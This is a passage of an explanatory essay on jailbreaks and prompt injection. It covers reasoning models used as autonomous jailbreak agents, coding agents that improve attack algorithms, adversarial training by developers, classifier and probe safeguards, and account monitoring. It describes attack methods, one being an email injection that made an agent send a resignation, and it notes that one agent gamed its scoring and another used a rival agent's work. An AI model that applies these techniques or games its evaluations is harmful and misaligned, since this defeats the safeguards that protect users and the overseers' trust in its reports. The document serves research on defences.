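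The finding is only a correlation, though, and there are duller explanations. Models that do well in one subject tend to do well in the rest, so the researchers were comparing several predictors that were all fairly good. With 22 attackers, a measured correlation of 0.90 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.77 to 0.96, and many of the attackers are relatives from the same model families. (The comparison between subjects is somewhat more reliable than this range implies, because each subject's score comes from the same models.)

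It's also possible that social-science questions measure general language skill more directly. A physics question on MMLU-Pro often needs a calculation, and a model could be poor at calculating but good at conversation. If so, a model trained without psychology data would know less psychology but attack just as well. An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by training copies of one model on different subjects and comparing them as attackers.

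### Reasoning models left to attack on their own

The attackers in the gap experiment no longer refused harmful requests, and they followed methods that researchers had designed. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) tested a simpler setup that needs less expertise. Four ordinary reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B, were given a harmful request and written instructions to persuade another model to answer it, and then worked without further guidance. Each attacker held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine targets about each of 70 requests, which made 2,520 conversations across the four attackers.

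Three language models rated every reply from 0 to 5 for harm. A 5 meant guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow, and only a 5 counted as success. When the researchers sent the 70 requests directly to the targets, without an attacker, no target scored a 5 on more than 3 of them.

The paper reports an overall attack success rate of 97.14%. This is the share of requests (68 of 70) that got the top rating in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target, not the share of conversations that succeeded. If each pairing had an independent 10% chance on a given request, at least one of the 36 would succeed about 98% of the time. In the same experiment, only 7.9% of individual replies about cybercrime and 2.3% of those about drugs got the top rating.

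Someone who only wants an answer can take it from whichever model produces it, so the 97% is a reasonable concern for the public. For a company that wants to know how well its own model holds up, the relevant result is that model's own, and results differed enormously between models.

| Target | Share of the 70 requests that reached the top harm rating with at least one attacker |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
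| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 61% |
| o4-mini | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

The attackers differed nearly as much. DeepSeek-R1 reached the top rating with at least one target on 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on only 13%. Qwen3 kept revealing its strategy to the target, despite instructions not to, and sometimes got confused about its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 had a milder problem, sometimes refusing on ethical grounds to continue once it recognised that the target had given in. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail, and it had the highest average harm score over whole conversations, although DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on slightly more requests.

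Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that jailbreaking has become cheap and accessible to non-experts. They also warn of an "alignment regression", in which each generation of reasoning models can undo the safeguards of earlier ones. The first conclusion is well supported, at least for the targets in the upper half of the table. The second goes beyond the evidence, because the experiment included no ordinary chat models as attackers and so can't show what reasoning adds. The direct requests aren't much of a comparison either, because each target had one chance to comply with a direct request but 40 chances across four attackers and ten turns each.

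The ratings also deserve some caution. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an attacker, a target and a judge, and Grok 3 was a target and a judge. On one standard measure, the three judges agreed only moderately. The researchers checked some of the harmful answers by hand but couldn't check them all, so some of the guidance rated 5 may have been wrong. A few of the requests, such as one about picking locks, were for information that is easy to find elsewhere.

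### Do the two studies agree?

The two studies agree on the main point. In both, capable attackers often beat models of their own generation, as the formula's 69% for equal scores would suggest. The formula is also consistent with the idea of an alignment regression, because a target that stays the same becomes steadily easier to attack as attackers improve. The exact rates aren't comparable, because Hagendorff and colleagues required the top harm rating and allowed one ten-turn conversation per pairing instead of up to 25 attempts. Combining four attackers also raises the figure for each target.

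However, differences in capability can't explain the spread between targets. Assuming the attackers would have scored about 0.80 on MMLU-Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet would have needed a score of about 0.98 for the formula to give a success rate of 3%. No model had come close to that score in 2025. Llama 3.1 70B also fits the formula poorly, since it resisted attacks far better than DeepSeek-V3, a newer and generally stronger model.

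Both cases look like the Llama outliers in the first study. Something other than general ability made these models hard to persuade, most likely their developers' safety work. An outside tester can't always tell whether a closed model's protection comes from its training or from filters the company runs around it, but this makes no difference to the developer's customers as long as the protection works.

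Qwen3 235B is an exception among the attackers. It failed mostly by not following instructions, and the first study would have recorded fewer such failures if removing refusals also made models more willing to act as attackers. An exam score may be a better predictor of a model's ability to attack than of what it does when an amateur asks it to attack. Amateurs won't keep relying on such models if an attacker that follows instructions more reliably is available.

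The studies also differ in a practical way that is bad for developers. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 Mini are closed models, and Hagendorff and colleagues used them as attackers just by giving them instructions. Attackers therefore don't have to wait for downloadable models to catch up. They can use a new closed model as soon as it is on sale, even against itself, which makes the capability gap zero from the first day. A developer can try to prevent this by training its models to refuse to attack other models, or by watching for customers who make them do so. Such refusals would hinder legitimate red-teamers, who give a model much the same instructions.

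### Will people still be able to red-team?

If success depends on the gap in capability between attacker and target, an attacker whose ability stays fixed will succeed less often as targets improve. Panfilov and colleagues treat human ability as fixed, and they expect that human red-teaming may become ineffective against future models.

Fewer members of the public could then talk a developer's model into misbehaving, but the developer's own testers would also find fewer faults. A company that relied on those testers could conclude that its model was safe when it was safe only from human attackers. According to the formula, an attacking model as capable as the target would still succeed on most requests.

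Some evidence fits the forecast. OpenAI's forty testers needed about twice as many attempts when o1-preview reasoned the longest as when it reasoned the least. But they still succeeded, and the experiment varied how long the model reasoned rather than the capability gap between the testers and the model.

The forecast extrapolates to people from 22 attackers that were all language models, and its formula requires an exam score for the person. Someone who is very good at jailbreaking might know little about chemistry or law and score badly on MMLU-Pro. Their skill could come from experience with chatbots or from knowing which jailbreaks worked recently. People also share jailbreaks that work and can use models to help them, so a person's ability isn't really fixed.

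The exam will also stop distinguishing between models as their scores approach the maximum. For a hypothetical team of experts who would together score 0.90, the formula predicts a 69% success rate against a target at 0.90, 38% against one at 0.95 and 3% against one at 0.99. Nearly the whole predicted decline happens in the last few points of the exam, where the results depend heavily on whether the answer key is right. If 3% of the answers in the key were wrong, a perfect model would score about 0.97, and the formula would never put the team's success rate against it below 19%. To test the forecast properly, researchers would need to have people attack increasingly capable models and to measure those models' capabilities with a harder test.

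### Attacks the trend leaves out

A general exam is an indirect measure of defensive ability. It tests whether a model knows the answers, while resisting a jailbreak requires the model to notice what a conversation is leading up to and apply its developer's rules. The two skills may have improved together so far because developers have worked on both. Training a model only to do better at mathematics could raise its MMLU-Pro score, and so widen the measured gap, without making it harder to jailbreak. Kini and colleagues' results suggest that such training can even make a model less robust.

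Both studies cover only attacks a person might attempt by talking. The attacker reads the target's reply and adjusts its next message. Someone who hides instructions in a web page usually can't do that, so the 69% and the 20% are not estimates for prompt injection.

The gap formula also doesn't apply to attacks like GCG, which use the target's weights and don't need an attacking model that can converse. An attacker far behind the target in general ability may still succeed with these attacks by using enough compute.

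## Does automated attack search help attackers or developers more?

Researchers wrote GCG and the other search algorithms that use a model's weights to attack it, so those algorithms improved only as fast as people thought of improvements. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, can now do some of that research. Panfilov and colleagues measured a different use of a capable model, in which the model itself writes messages meant to persuade the target. A message may stop working once the developer trains against it, whereas a better algorithm can produce new attacks on the next model too.

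### Agents that improve the algorithm

The main evidence comes from *Claudini* (2026), which gave a coding agent a library of 33 published attack methods with their results, and a script that scored new methods under a fixed compute budget. The agent repeatedly read the results, wrote a new variant and had the script score it, and each variant joined the library. In most runs the agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

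The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released for screening the inputs and outputs of other models. An attack succeeded if it made this filter judge a harmful request to be safe, which is only the first step towards getting an answer from the model behind it. The agent developed its methods on one harmful request, and the researchers then tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best published method got 19 of the 40 past the filter, while the agent's best methods from two independent runs got 30 and 32 past it. The researchers picked the best of about 100 versions from each run using the same 40 requests, so the agent's results are probably slightly inflated, though the best published method was chosen in the same way.

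The second test measured whether the agent's algorithms work on models it had never seen. The agent developed them on three small, older models, where the task was to make the model output random strings of text. The researchers then ran the best ones on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 with adversarial training against prompt injection. The attack had to make the model output the word "Hacked" instead of following the user's instruction. It worked on all 50 test instructions, compared with 82% for the best published method after automated tuning. Since the published method already succeeded so often, there was little room for improvement, and the result on the filter is probably better evidence of what the agents add.

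Most of the agent's progress came from combining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. Its few new ideas were mostly ways for a search to escape a dead end. But the agent did more than tune settings, since by its sixth experiment it had beaten the best result that a conventional tuning program reached with 100 trials on each of 25 published methods.

To test how much the library mattered, the researchers ran the loop again with only GCG to start from, although the agents could still use the internet. The score measures how far the target is from producing the chosen string with certainty, so lower is better. Opus 4.6 scored 0.12 with the full library and 2.12 with only GCG, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1.06 and 6.03. These agents depend heavily on earlier human work, which both attackers and developers can read. Attackers don't need to repeat the search, because the researchers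 released the resulting algorithms.

Attackers don't need a closed model to run the search, either. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 0.24 on strings it hadn't seen during development, about the same as Opus 4.6 at 0.26, and its best algorithm also succeeded every time against Meta-SecAlign-70B. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, scored 2.10, only a little better than the best tuned method at 2.45. So a closed developer that blocked its own models from doing this kind of work would not stop an attacker who could run Kimi. The agents do need some supervision. Opus 4.6 started gaming the scoring in one run after it stopped finding real improvements, and GPT-5.5 tried to build on the work of a rival agent that was using the same computers.

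All of these algorithms need the target's weights. The algorithm carried over from the small models to Meta-SecAlign, but the researchers still had to run it on Meta-SecAlign's own weights to produce each attack. They see limited potential for serious misuse for that reason. This requirement protects deployers of open-weight models less, since an outsider can search on a private copy and send the deployer's assistant only the injection that worked. To attack a closed model, an attacker would have to search on a similar open-weight model and hope that the attack carried over.

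That limit is specific to this family of algorithms, though, and doesn't apply to all agents that improve attacks. *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) used a similar loop on jailbreaks written in ordinary language, where the agent had access only to the targets' replies. Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly rewrote a program that generates jailbreak prompts, and three models from different companies voted on whether each reply was harmful. On models not used in the search, 200 of the resulting prompts had an average success rate 17 percentage points higher than the best existing collection. The full run cost $116 and took about 15 hours.

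Some of the 17 points may come from developers having had time to train against the older collections. But the agent's freedom to rewrite the program mattered. In a separate test, about 46% of attempts against GPT-4.1 succeeded late in the run when the agent could change only numerical settings, compared with 64% when it could add new templates and 79% when it could change anything.

### Developers search with better access

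A developer can run any of these searches on its own model before release and then train the model on the attacks it finds. It also has advantages that outsiders lack. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists access to the weights, knowledge of the company's own defences and a large supply of compute. Atlas is a web browser in which an AI agent can click and type for the user. OpenAI trained a language model to attack that agent, let it test each injection in a simulator, and showed it the agent's full reasoning, which users never see. One of its attacks was an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply.

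OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks and gave it to every Atlas user. It didn't publish success rates from before and after, so it isn't clear how much the update helped.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Google DeepMind, 2025) does publish them. The company ran three automated attacks on Gemini 2.0, using text in an email or calendar entry to try to make the model pass on private information, such as the user's passport number. It used the successful injections to generate thousands more, paired them with safe responses, and trained Gemini 2.5 on the pairs. The training data included attacks through the email tool but not the calendar tool. The company then ran the three attacks from scratch on Gemini 2.5. The table gives the share of test conversations in which the attacker's best injection obtained the passport number, first for Gemini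 2.0 and then for Gemini 2.5.

| Attack | Email tool (in the training) | Calendar tool (not in the training) |
|---|---|---|
| TAP, in ordinary language | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic, in ordinary language | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search, with random strings | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

Google DeepMind reports the improvement as a 47-point fall in the average of the six rates, from 89% to 42%. But an attacker who picks the best of the three methods still succeeds 53.6% of the time through email and 94.6% through the calendar. TAP also needed no more queries to find its best injections than it had against Gemini 2.0.

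The training nearly eliminated the attacks that use gibberish but did much less against those that use ordinary language, which is roughly what Gleave had expected of adversarial training. The Google researchers think Gemini 2.5's greater capability is a likely reason why the training did less against the ordinary-language attacks. If so, some of the developer's gain from training only offset a weakness that came with the more capable model. The researchers didn't test this explanation by giving the same training to models of different ability.

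OpenAI put far more effort into the attacker in 2026. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacking model that began as GPT-5.5 and then received about as much further training as OpenAI gives its main products at the equivalent stage. The model learned through self-play, in which attacker and defender train against each other. GPT-Red earned a reward when its attack worked within set rules, such as changing only one search result, while the defending models earned a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. As each side improved, the other got harder practice.

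In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues tested whether this produces better defenders. They trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could try out its attacks first, and a model that kept learning. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and was the most robust on separate tests. This is better evidence for the method than a comparison of two product releases, which differ in many other ways.

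GPT-Red was also a strong attacker. OpenAI's own summary, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that in a copy of a public prompt injection contest, it found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The difference is probably due partly to the chance to test attacks first, since GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans without that chance and considerably better with it. OpenAI only uses GPT-Red internally, so outsiders can't use it to attack OpenAI's models or other companies' models.

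OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of one class of attack, which disguises the attacker's text as the model's own reasoning, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1. Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 worked in the contest scenarios. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, where the attacker types to the model, and that the training didn't reduce the model's ordinary abilities.

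Anthropic's numbers show a similar improvement. It trains its models on simulated web pages that contain injections, and in November 2025 it tested several of them against an automated attacker with 100 attempts per scenario. Of the attacks that a model encountered, 13.8% succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0% against the newer and larger Opus 4.5. *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, Anthropic's 2026 post about its browser extension, reports that no attack in its original test worked on its latest models. Anthropic retired that test and had professional red-teamers supply stronger attacks. Without extra safeguards, these succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5.

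### Do the fixes hold against new attacks?

All of these figures come from companies testing their own products, and a developer can easily get a good result by testing a model on attacks like the ones it trained on. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading such tests can be. The group, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences adaptively, meaning that they adjusted each attack to suit the defence and put substantial resources into it. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

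Three of the 12 defences relied on training against known attacks, and all three failed. One was Meta-SecAlign, the model that Claudini's algorithms later attacked. A fixed set of injections had succeeded against it 2% of the time, but an adaptive search that rewrote its injections in ordinary language succeeded 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues think these defences had learned to recognise a limited set of examples. They compare this to image classifiers, which adversarial training made meaningfully robust only when it searched for new attacks throughout training, and then only against the kinds of attack it had searched for.

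Google DeepMind found the same problem in its own model. When its researchers replayed 1,799 attacks designed for Gemini 2.0, using tools left out of the training, the success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. But a new search for attacks on Gemini 2.5 still reached a 94.6% success rate through the calendar. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* acknowledges that the replay alone would have led the team to the wrong conclusion.

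The results for GPT-5.6 hold up better, but they don't fully meet the same standard. It resisted every one of the contest's human attacks that OpenAI replayed, which is weak evidence because people had written them for earlier models. Wallace and colleagues also ran harder tests. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half, and they kept back some datasets and all agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6's robustness rose above 50% on these tests and reached 89% at best. So the training carried over to attacks and tasks the model hadn't seen, but somewhere between a tenth and a half of the attacks still worked. (Errors in the scoring may account for some of those.)

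GPT-Red was adaptive in the sense that it could try its attacks on GPT-5.6. But it had learned to attack by practising on models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. A stricter test would train a new attacker, ideally built by a different team, against the finished GPT-5.6.

In Anthropic's two tests, its November 2025 safeguards worked much less well against the stronger attacks. In the first test, adding the improved safeguards cut the success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%, a reduction of more than four-fifths. In the later test, which used stronger attacks, the best safeguards from November 2025 cut it only from 17.6% to 16.7%, or by about a twentieth. The two tests used different settings and ways of scoring, so the rates aren't exactly comparable, but the difference is large. Anthropic's newer safeguards do far better on the later test, but their value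 depends on how well they stop attacks developed after it.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether an attacker with a great deal of compute could break a defence, but not how much the attack would cost. A defence that fails their test could still make attacks too expensive for most people. Most of the 12 defences also came from published research and had no training on anything like GPT-Red's scale.

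### One success against a fix for everyone

An attacker needs only one attack that works, while the developer has to stop them all. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which a single strong injection against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Repeated attempts helped, but less than they would have if each had an independent 4.7% chance, in which case at least one of 100 would succeed about 99% of the time. Some scenarios apparently resisted everything the attackers tried.

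Developers can also reuse a single discovery, because training a closed model against one attack can protect all its users, including those who haven't been attacked yet. How much this helps depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who plants an injection on a popular web page gains in proportion to the success rate, so a fall from 17.6% to 3.8% would spare nearly four-fifths of the victims. Someone who wants one company's files needs only one success, and the same fall would raise the average number of attempts needed from about 6 to about 26 if attempts were independent.

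Newer models resist repeated attacks better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a Gray Swan test in which the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. No attack worked on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but even if those scenarios were a random sample of the ones attackers use, the true success rate could still be about 2%.

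The reply works only for attacks the developer finds or anticipates. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the defender does better when both sides tend to find the same holes, and the evidence from automated search is mixed on whether they will. Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 independently arrived at the same main idea for an attack algorithm, so a developer that ran such a search might well have found what an attacker with Kimi would find. But the two Opus 4.6 runs against OpenAI's filter ended with very different algorithms. Wallace and colleagues also found that attacks an early version of GPT-Red developed against one model didn't always work on others. This makes it harder for attackers to practise on an open-weight model and then attack a closed one. It also means a developer can't rely on attacks found against an older model to protect a newer one.

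People may also find holes that automated searches miss. On a subset of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 participants in a contest collectively succeeded on every test. Anthropic said in November 2025 that human experts consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks. GPT-Red's 84%, against 13% for humans, suggests that this is changing, at least where the scenario and goal are fixed in advance. Wallace and colleagues caution that humans may still think of scenarios and kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

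Automated attack search helps the developer of a closed model more than it helps attackers, although OpenAI doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully solved. The developer of an open-weight model has this advantage only until release, because attackers can then keep searching the same weights with newer agents.

The evidence for the developer's advantage also comes almost entirely from prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks for harmful content, multi-turn attacks and attacks that use images. Jailbreaks, which AutoRISE searched for cheaply, may be harder to train away because, as Zaremba and colleagues argued, the rules on what to refuse can be ambiguous.

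## How can the developer of a closed model keep the gain?

The developer of a closed model can defend against jailbreaks with more than training, because every request passes through the developer's computers. It can add a classifier safeguard, a separate model that screens what users send and what the main model writes. It can also patch either model after release, limit how many requests an account makes, and restrict or close accounts that trigger many flags. OpenAI used most of these measures for GPT-5.6 because it considered no single safeguard enough against determined misuse.

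Multiple layers of defense help most when they fail on different attacks. Suppose a model alone refuses 90% of jailbreak attempts and a classifier alone catches 95%. If their failures are independent, only 0.5% of attempts succeed. If every attempt that gets past the classifier also gets past the model, 5% succeed, the same as with the classifier alone.

None of these measures works against someone who holds the weights. A classifier is a separate program, so anyone running the model on their own machine can leave it out. They can also ignore patches, and they have no account for the developer to limit or close. Only the refusals the developer trained into the model come with the weights.

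### Screening with Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic has published probably the most detailed account of a classifier safeguard for a commercial model. Its 2025 Constitutional Classifiers are language models that the company trains on artificial conversations, using a written set of rules (the "constitution") about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The original version increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real requests, which limited its use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company reduced the computation and made the safeguard harder to beat.

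The older design used one classifier to read the user's prompt and another to read the answer without the prompt. Attackers exploited this separation by getting the model to answer in coded language, which can seem harmless without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer against the prompt while the main model is still writing. This used about 50% more compute because a larger model had to read all the answers.

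To reduce the cost, they put a smaller model in front of the exchange classifier. The small model reads all traffic and passes on only what looks suspicious, about 10%. A false alarm at this stage sends the exchange to the larger classifier instead of causing a refusal, so the small model can have a low threshold for flagging. It costs about a third as much to run as the exchange classifier, so the pair costs 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43%, of what the exchange classifier would cost on all traffic.

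The final system replaces the small model with a probe. The probe takes a weighted sum of the main model's activations, the numbers that model computes internally as it writes, and turns the sum into a score for how harmful the exchange looks. This adds very little computation because the main model has already computed the activations. For Google's Gemma models, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running even the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

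The probe was hard to train because each training conversation has a single label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to score every token. A harmful answer can begin like a harmless one, and a probe that learned to flag the shared opening would trigger a refusal in both cases. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight in training to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't trigger a refusal.

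In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that Anthropic built from Claude Haiku 4.5, its small, cheap model. The system then combines the two scores, giving the probe's score 55% of the weight. In tests on past jailbreak attempts, the scores of the probe and the classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers. This makes combining them more useful, for the same reason as in the example of the two layers.

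Anthropic tested each system by offering outside red-teamers up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the campaign, for an attack that worked on eight questions about these weapons. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of the eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 100,000 queries | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Share of real requests refused |
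|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 in 695,000 queries | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 in 569,000 | 0.9 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system and found one successful attack, which took 30 hours to find. They found too few vulnerabilities to rank the newer systems against each other. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the two-stage one, testers would still have found at most one vulnerability almost half the time. There is stronger evidence that the newer systems as a group are less vulnerable than the older design. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to the newer systems, and if all the systems were equally vulnerable, a difference this large from the older design would arise by chance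 about one time in twenty.

Cunningham and colleagues also report that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning an attack that gets the system to answer all eight questions in enough detail. The one high-risk vulnerability would count as universal under the usual definition, which requires success on only most requests.

The final system refused one request in 2,000 during a month-long trial on real traffic. The paper compares this 0.05% with the original version's 0.38%, but Anthropic's later copy of the older design refused only 0.073%. Most of the fall in refusals therefore came before the new design. The new design clearly reduced the extra computation needed. If the older design still added 23%, the final system would add less than 1%.

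### Better models or better engineering?

Anthropic changed several things between these tests. The main classifier moved from Claude Haiku 3.5 to the more capable Haiku 4.5. The protected model was Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the first test, Opus 4 in the next two and Sonnet 4.5 in the last. Partway through, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward and gave testers more help. The results therefore don't clearly show how much of the improvement came from better base models.

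The cost savings are easier to attribute. The cost fell about 43-fold from the exchange classifier to the final system. The newer classifier model and more efficient software together account for a factor of about 3, the cheap first screen for about 1.8, and the probe for about 8. The factor of 8 comes mostly from engineering, because the expensive classifier was a version of Haiku 4.5 both before and after that change.

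It is harder to tell how much of the gain in robustness came from the design and how much from the better model. The switch to an exchange classifier halved the vulnerability rate, even though the main classifier's base model was no newer. This suggests that the design mattered, but the exchange classifier's rate is based on only two vulnerabilities. The later move to Haiku 4.5 left the rate almost unchanged. The better model may have made up for attacks that the lightweight screen missed, or neither the model nor the screen may have had much effect.

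Cunningham and colleagues also ran a more controlled test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, with every classifier set to refuse the same share of ordinary conversations. The Haiku 4.5 classifier stopped more attacks than one a third of its size, and adding the probe to Haiku 4.5 stopped even more, so capability and engineering both helped. But the attackers had no chance to adapt to the new defences, and Nasr and colleagues' results show that such tests can make defences look stronger than they are. Cunningham and colleagues also chose the weights for combining the probe and classifier using the same attacks they tested the combination on.

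A more capable main model may be harder to screen. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models from the leading companies, points out that the model and an attacker might communicate in a language that a weaker classifier can't interpret. A developer that upgrades its main model may therefore have to upgrade the classifier too and pay more to run it.

### When an attack gets through

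Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that experts working outside Anthropic's reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic study, reports that an automated attack evaded the company's deployed classifiers on 92% to 100% of a small set of 25 harmful prompts, depending on the model.

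The developer can then fix the flaw. OpenAI's procedure for GPT-5.6 is to reproduce each reported jailbreak, put a fix in place and test again. OpenAI says it later tested GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. Such tests stop old flaws from returning but don't reveal new ones.

A patch also depends on somebody telling the developer about the jailbreak. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that outside researchers need better ways to report what they find. The developer then has to decide which reports are urgent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has drafted a common severity scale for this. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the scale has separate scores for how much a jailbreak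 adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools scores zero on the first.

During development, Cunningham and colleagues also found that ordinary software bugs could work as jailbreaks. For example, a classifier can't block requests that never reach it because of a configuration error.

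### What monitoring accounts can add

Searching for an attack leaves a record of queries that the developer can see. In Anthropic's tests, people sent an average of about 53,000 queries for each high-risk vulnerability they found in the older design, and 198,000 for the only one they found in the final system. Cunningham and colleagues counted only testers who had more than 5% of their queries refused. For ordinary traffic, the refusal rate was below 0.1% with all four systems. The testers could continue despite the refusals, but a paying customer with that record would stand out.

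If a developer closed each account after 50 refusals, someone who had 5% of their queries refused could send about 1,000 queries per account, so 198,000 queries would take about 200 accounts. Opening that many would be a serious nuisance for one person but not for a well-funded group. The estimate is rough because the queries came from many testers, and a skilled attacker working alone might need far fewer queries.

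Account histories can also reveal harm that no single message shows. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) cites a cyber espionage campaign in which attackers split their intrusions into many requests to Claude, each of which looked plausible. Anthropic disrupted the campaign partly by identifying and banning the accounts involved. A classifier that judged one exchange at a time might have passed every request.

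A developer can make the model more cautious with a suspicious user alone, instead of banning them. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of borderline requests from users it has flagged as high risk, and it also applies stricter safeguards to their accounts. A biology student with a clean record then doesn't face the same restrictions as a suspected attacker. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, because it doesn't know who is using the model.

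All of this assumes the developer can link an attacker's activity to one identity. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* acknowledges that a determined attacker could rotate between accounts, although opening and switching accounts may itself look unusual.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) tested how well a provider can detect groups of accounts working together to copy a model by collecting its answers. This leaves much more evidence than asking for a few dangerous instructions. With 50 colluding accounts among 1,000, three detectors each caught one type of campaign in at least 75% of weeks. With 50 among 10,000, two of the detectors almost never caught it, but the third still caught it every week. A group can therefore hide more easily in a popular service, but a good enough detector can still find it. The detectors also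 did much worse when their baseline of past traffic included queries from the campaign.

Monitoring helps least against someone who already has a working jailbreak. A user who gets one from a friend may need only a few queries, none of which the classifier flags. The developer might detect the misuse later and close the account, but the user keeps the answer. Attackers can also search for a jailbreak on an open-weight model, where the closed model's developer can't see their queries, though this helps them only if the resulting attack also works on the closed model.

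Banning accounts also does little against prompt injection. The person who hides instructions in a web page may have no account with the developer. The suspicious activity appears in the victim's account, and the developer has no reason to ban the victim.

### How long experts take to find a jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) is the best outside source on these defences. It gives the time the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse. For one leading model, they needed 10 minutes and used a weakness that was already public. For another, released six months later, they needed more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and had to invent a new attack.

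That is a large improvement, but it comes from one pair of models. The institute didn't name them or say whether the same company made both. If two companies made them, some of the increase may reflect a difference in spending on safeguards rather than six months of progress. The attacks also remained very effective, getting the older model to comply with 98% of harmful requests and the newer one with 89%.

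Other comparisons in the same report show that the protection is uneven. In each, the institute measured how long experts took to find a strong universal jailbreak.

| Comparison | Less protected | Better protected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two recent models from different companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| Other harms and biological misuse, on the same model | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
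| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed model | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 15 |

The weaker of the two companies in the first row did hardly better than the open-weight model, so controlling the service had helped it very little. The second row shows that a developer can protect a model well on one subject and leave it almost unprotected on others, because some classifiers cover only one kind of harm. Biological weapons may also be easier to guard against, since fewer people have innocent reasons to ask about them. Many security staff ask the same questions as attackers so that they can defend their systems, and a classifier for cyberattacks has to let them through.

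The institute found little sign that capability itself provides protection. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a difficult science exam, with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. The scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes most of the variation to how much effort and money developers spend on safeguards. That fits the exceptions in Panfilov and colleagues' study, where early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their exam scores predicted.

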